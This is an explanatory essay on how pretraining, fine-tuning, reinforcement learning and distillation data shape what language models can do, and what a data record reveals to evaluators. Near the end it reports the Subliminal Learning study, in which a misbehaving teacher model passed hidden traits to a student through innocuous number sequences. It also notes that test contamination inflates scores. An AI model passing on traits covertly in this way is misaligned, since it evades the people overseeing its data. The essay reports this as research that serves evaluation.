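Developers rarely label every instruction with the ability it requires. *CDT* (Mo, Ma and colleagues, 2025) introduces a system for doing this, which labels each instruction by cognition, domain and task. The cognition label is one of 18 abilities used to carry out a request, such as forming a hypothesis, and these are based on a psychological theory of human intelligence. The domain is one of 33 subjects, such as history, and the task is one of 16 types, such as answering a question from a given text. This makes 9,504 possible combinations.

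Mo and colleagues had GPT-4o label a sample of instructions, then trained three small models to reproduce its labels. The small models matched GPT-4o on 93 percent of the cognition labels and about 81 percent of each of the other two types. If the errors are independent, all three labels match for only about 61 percent of instructions, so a count of rare label combinations will contain many mistakes.

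They used the labels to calculate two figures for a dataset:

coverage = |*T*| / |*F*|

balance = −Σ *p*(*t*) log *p*(*t*)

*F* is the set of all possible combinations, *T* is the set that occurs in the dataset, and *p*(*t*) is the share of examples with combination *t*. A dataset with four of the 9,504 possible combinations has a coverage of 0.04 percent. With natural logarithms, its balance is 1.39 if the four are equally common, but 0.17 if one makes up 97 percent of the examples and the others 1 percent each.

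Mo and colleagues calculated coverage and balance for eight public instruction datasets and compared these figures with how models trained on each dataset scored on AlpacaEval, a test of general chat. Models trained on data with higher coverage and balance generally scored higher. This is weak evidence that breadth caused the higher scores, because there were only eight datasets and they also differed in other ways.

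The exceptions are more useful to an evaluator. Alpaca-GPT4, Unnatural Instructions and Self-Instruct had similar coverage and balance but produced models of very different quality. Mo and colleagues think this is because GPT-4 wrote the responses in Alpaca-GPT4, while much weaker models wrote those in the other two. The labels describe only the requests, not the quality of the responses, so they can help an evaluator choose which abilities to test but not predict the scores.

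In a better-controlled experiment, Mo and colleagues used the labels to choose a fifth of a pool of 270,000 examples, covering as many combinations as possible, and fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on that fifth. The model averaged 44.3 on five benchmarks, compared with 42.7 when trained on a random fifth and 43.8 when trained on the whole pool. But it scored 38.8 on difficult reasoning tasks, down from 41.6 before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on broad instruction data can therefore make a model worse at reasoning even when the data includes reasoning.

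### What later training can't fully replace

In *Comprehensive Study of Bilingual and Multi-category Instruction Pre-training*, Kodama and Oda (2026) tested whether instruction data can supply any ability a model lacks, in which case evaluators could ignore the earlier training data. They took four base models with between 1 and 2 billion parameters and added a training stage between pretraining and fine-tuning. For this stage, they collected about 130 million requests and responses in English and Japanese, divided them into code, mathematics, reasoning and general requests, and varied the mix. They then fine-tuned every model on the same set of about a million examples.

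The finished models averaged 37 percent on GSM8K's word problems when the extra stage contained equal amounts of the four categories. They averaged 24 percent when that stage left out mathematics, even though the later fine-tuning included it. Some of this difference probably reflects practice for the test, because the extra mathematics included GSM8K's training questions. Leaving code out of the extra stage lowered the average on HumanEval from 29 to 24 percent.

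Kodama and Oda conclude that programming ability is mostly settled before the final fine-tuning, while mathematics and reasoning keep improving during it. Their results only partly support their further claim that fine-tuning did little for models that had seen no examples of a category in the extra stage. Models that had seen no reasoning examples in that stage still improved by 25.5 percent on English reasoning questions during fine-tuning, but they finished at 3.42 out of 10, below the 4.01 of models trained on the equal mix.

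Language labels were also an unreliable guide. Models trained only on English requests usually did worse on English questions than models trained on a mix of English and Japanese, so an evaluator who looked only at the amount of English would have expected the wrong models to do better.

Other abilities depend heavily on the last stages of training. *MobileLLM-R2* (Zhao, Chang and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2.5-billion-parameter model that Meta designed to run on phones. The paper compares two kinds of data for the main fine-tuning stage, long solutions to problems and "agentic" examples, in which a model works through a task in several steps and uses tools. SWE-Bench Verified tests whether a model can fix real faults in software projects.

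| Fine-tuning data | MATH500 | SWE-Bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Long solutions only | 90.8% | 0.0% |
| Agentic examples only | 30.0% | 25.4% |
| Both | 91.2% | 27.0% |

All three models had trained on plenty of code, and the one that scored zero on SWE-Bench could solve other programming problems. To predict such different scores, someone would have to check whether the examples labeled "code" in the instruction data involved working with tools.

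### One attempt or many

Reinforcement learning is harder than fine-tuning to describe in a data record, because the model learns from its own answers. A developer can publish the problems and the program that checks the answers, but neither contains the solutions the model will find. Researchers disagree about whether this training gives a model new abilities or makes it more reliable at what it could already do.

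Much of the evidence uses a measure called pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* answers is correct. Researchers usually collect more answers than they need and calculate it from those. If a model gives *n* answers to a problem and *c* are correct,

pass@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. If two of ten answers are correct, pass@1 is 1 − 8/10, or 20 percent. For three attempts, pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or 53 percent.

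Training can raise a model's pass@1 while lowering its pass@256. For example, a base model might solve problem A on 10 percent of its attempts and problem B on 2 percent. After reinforcement learning, it might solve A on 90 percent of attempts and never solve B. Its average pass@1 would rise from 6 to 45 percent. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the base model would almost certainly solve both, while the trained model would solve only A.

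### The case that training mostly makes existing solutions likelier

A common form of reinforcement learning, called GRPO, shows why a model might have trouble learning anything new. The model answers the same problem several times, and the training program scores each answer by comparing its reward with the others:

*A* = (*r* − mean reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Training makes answers with a positive *A* more probable and answers with a negative *A* less probable. If one of eight answers is correct, its *A* is about 2.65 and each of the others has an *A* of about −0.38. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so the model learns nothing from the problem. The model can therefore learn directly only from problems that it already solves some of the time.

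In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared how models did on mathematics, programming and problems with images before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models did better with one attempt at each problem, but the original models usually overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B on competition mathematics, in percent.

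| Stage | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 steps | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 steps | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 steps | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

After the first 150 steps, the model kept improving on its training problems but gained only about 3 points on new ones. Meanwhile, the share of new problems it could solve in 256 attempts fell by more than 4 points.

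Yue and colleagues also listed the problems each model could solve. On AIME 2024, the trained model solved 19 problems, all among the 23 that the base model solved. On a group of programming problems, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, only one of which the base model had not solved.

Every AIME answer is a whole number below 1,000, so a model might guess a correct one given enough attempts. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest AIME problems. Leaving out one unclear case, the base model had at least one sound solution for five of six problems, and the trained model had at least one for four of six. Results were similar on programming tests, which are much harder to pass by guessing.

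Yue and colleagues did not find this narrowing in all their results. On the new mathematics problems, models trained with three of the six methods slightly exceeded the base model's pass@256. On MATH500, an easier test, pass@256 rose from 96.2 to 97.2 percent after 150 training steps before falling to 95.4. The models were also small and their training was short. Yue and colleagues leave open whether much more training, or training in which a model repeatedly acts and sees the results, would change the outcome.

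Distillation had a different effect. A version of Qwen trained on solutions from the stronger DeepSeek-R1 solved more problems than its base model, no matter how many attempts the models were given. The student model learns directly from the teacher's solutions, which can include steps the student would never have produced.

### The case that training creates new skills

Longer training has produced some counterexamples. Nvidia's *ProRL* (2025) reports training a 1.5-billion-parameter model with more than 2,000 steps of reinforcement learning, on subjects ranging from mathematics to logic puzzles. The trained model solved some puzzles that the starting model had failed on every attempt. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also argues that training can take a model beyond its base, using a curriculum, which usually means moving from easier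 problems to harder ones. That could overcome the difficulty with GRPO, because practice on easier problems may enable the model to solve ones it could not solve at first.

Such results don't rule out that the model already had the ability and needed more attempts to show it. The strongest evidence comes from invented tasks, where researchers know what the model has learned. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, taught a model made-up functions that rearrange or change text. They then used reinforcement learning to train it on problems that apply one function to the output of another. The model learned to solve new combinations, including longer chains than any it had practiced. When the researchers fine-tuned the model on correct solutions instead, it didn't gain the same ability.

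Whether this counts as a new ability depends partly on how one defines the term, because the model had already learned every function and reinforcement learning arguably only trained it to use them together. Under either definition, an evaluator who had tested each function separately would have been wrong about what the trained model could do with them.

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, help explain why researchers get different results from reinforcement learning. They trained small models from scratch on artificial mathematics problems, so they controlled everything the models had seen. Reinforcement learning increased the number of problems a model could solve when given 128 attempts at each, but only when the problems were somewhat harder than those in pretraining. The number didn't increase when the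 model had already mastered the problems or when they were far too hard.

They also tested whether models could use a familiar kind of reasoning in a new setting, such as a problem about a school instead of a zoo. Reinforcement learning helped models do this when about 1 percent of the pretraining data came from the new setting, but failed when there was almost none. This combines the two positions, because reinforcement learning can extend an ability, but only if pretraining has provided a basis for it. The experiments used small models and artificial problems, so the 1 percent figure may not apply to medicine or law.

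### Reading a pretraining record under each view

If reinforcement learning mostly strengthens existing solutions, the pretraining data helps show the limits of what the finished model can do. It would still be a poor guide to the model's usual performance. In Yue and colleagues' experiment, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 from 9.9 to 42.5 percent with the same pretraining data. A customer who asks a pharmacy's chatbot one question gets one answer, so this increase matters even if the original model could have produced the right answer after many attempts. Repeated attempts are useful mainly when the answers are easy to check, as with a computer program.

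If reinforcement learning can also create skills, evaluators who rely on pretraining data may underestimate what a model can do. They would need to know which problems the developer used in reinforcement learning and test combinations of the skills involved. They couldn't rule out an ability just because neither the pretraining text nor the base model shows it. This is especially important for dangerous abilities, since harmless skills might combine into a harmful one.

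On either view, testing the base model many times can add to what the record shows. Zhao and colleagues measured how much their phone model gained from extra attempts:

sampling lift = pass@16 − pass@1

They post-trained many saved versions of the model in the same way. Once the sampling lift stopped growing during pretraining, later versions improved little after post-training. A formula combining the lift with 20 benchmark scores also predicted how well later versions would use tools. The code benchmarks contributed most to the prediction, which fits the idea that calling a tool resembles programming.

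Zhao and colleagues regard this as consistent with Yue and colleagues' view, but the support is indirect because Zhao and colleagues used fine-tuning and distillation for post-training rather than reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The result is more useful as a forecasting method for developers, who have the saved versions of the model and can test them before paying for post-training.

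### Qwen2.5 and rewards for wrong answers

Many of these experiments used Qwen2.5, a family of models that the Chinese company Alibaba released in 2024. It improves quickly under reinforcement learning, and anyone can download it. Alibaba trained it on 18 trillion tokens but hasn't published the data, so outsiders can't search it for test questions.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) describes a way around this. The researchers gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60 percent of each question in MATH-500, a widely used selection of problems from MATH. The model completed the rest exactly for 54.6 percent of the questions, compared with 3.8 percent for Llama 3.1 8B. On a set of problems that appeared after Qwen2.5, Qwen's rate fell to zero. This is strong evidence that Qwen had seen many of the older questions, though it doesn't show how they got into the training data or whether anyone put them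 there deliberately.

Another group had already found, in *Spurious Rewards* (2025), that Qwen's improvement hardly depended on what the model was rewarded for. Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with correct rewards raised its MATH-500 score by about 29 points. Random rewards raised it by about 21 points, and rewarding wrong answers raised it by about 24. Random rewards and rewards for wrong answers did little or nothing for most of the Llama and OLMo models in the study.

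There are at least two explanations. Training may have made it easier for Qwen to recall answers it had memorized. *Spurious Rewards* gives more weight to the explanation that training strengthened Qwen's habit of writing Python code while reasoning about mathematics problems, even though it had no way to run the code. Qwen did this in about 65 percent of its answers before training and over 90 percent afterward, and its answers with code were more often correct. Random rewards can strengthen such a habit because the training method limits each change to the model in a way that tends to favor what the model already does most.

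*Reasoning or Memorization?* used newly generated arithmetic problems, which Qwen couldn't have seen, to separate learning from memory. Only correct rewards produced steady improvement on these problems. Reinforcement learning can therefore work as intended on Qwen, but a higher score on an old mathematics test is poor evidence that it did.

The contamination also affects the dispute about whether training adds new abilities. Yue and colleagues relied mainly on Qwen2.5, and a base model that has memorized a solution may well produce it once in 256 attempts. That would make the base model look more capable and training seem to add less. Their results on recent programming problems are less open to this objection, and Yue and colleagues found the same pattern with Llama 3.1 on mathematics.

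Ettinger and colleagues made RL-Zero partly to avoid such problems. They removed training problems that overlapped with OLMo 3's pretraining and midtraining data, all of which is public. They also warn that correcting a prompt's format can improve a score more than the reinforcement learning does. An evaluator with a closed model can apply the simplest of these checks by using problems written after the model's release and giving each version a prompt that suits it.

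### What a synthetic dataset can pass on

A topic label poorly describes training text written by another language model, because a model trained on that text can learn the other model's methods and mistakes along with the subject. The coverage figures in *CDT* already showed part of this problem, since similar requests produced very different models depending on the source of the answers.

The phone model shows how much a record of training data can differ from what a model learned. Its pretraining data had 1.2 trillion tokens, about 58 percent of them from one collection of web pages. Another 16 percent was text that Llama 3 8B had written to connect subjects, such as explanations of code in ordinary language. But at each position, the phone model learned to match the probabilities assigned by Muse-Glimmer-30B, a larger Meta model, instead of learning to predict the next token in the text.

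As in other kinds of distillation, the student could benefit from text that only the teacher was trained on. This may be one reason it performed so well for a model trained on 1.2 trillion tokens. An evaluator who compared it with other models by token count alone would probably underestimate it.

Teacher models can even pass on traits unrelated to the topic of the training data. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues told GPT-4.1 nano that it loved owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed anything that wasn't a plain list of numbers and fine-tuned another copy of the model on the rest. This student model named the owl as its favorite animal more than 60 percent of the time, up from 12 percent before fine-tuning. In other experiments, a teacher trained to behave badly passed on some of that behavior through numbers that looked harmless.

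The effect usually disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models, so the finding doesn't show that any synthetic text can carry any trait. It matters most when a developer uses one version of a model to write training data for the next, as Meta did with Llama 3. The record would correctly describe Cloud and colleagues' dataset as numbers, and a person who read every line would find no mention of owls. An evaluator who knew which model had written the numbers could test that model for unwanted traits and then look for the same traits in the student.
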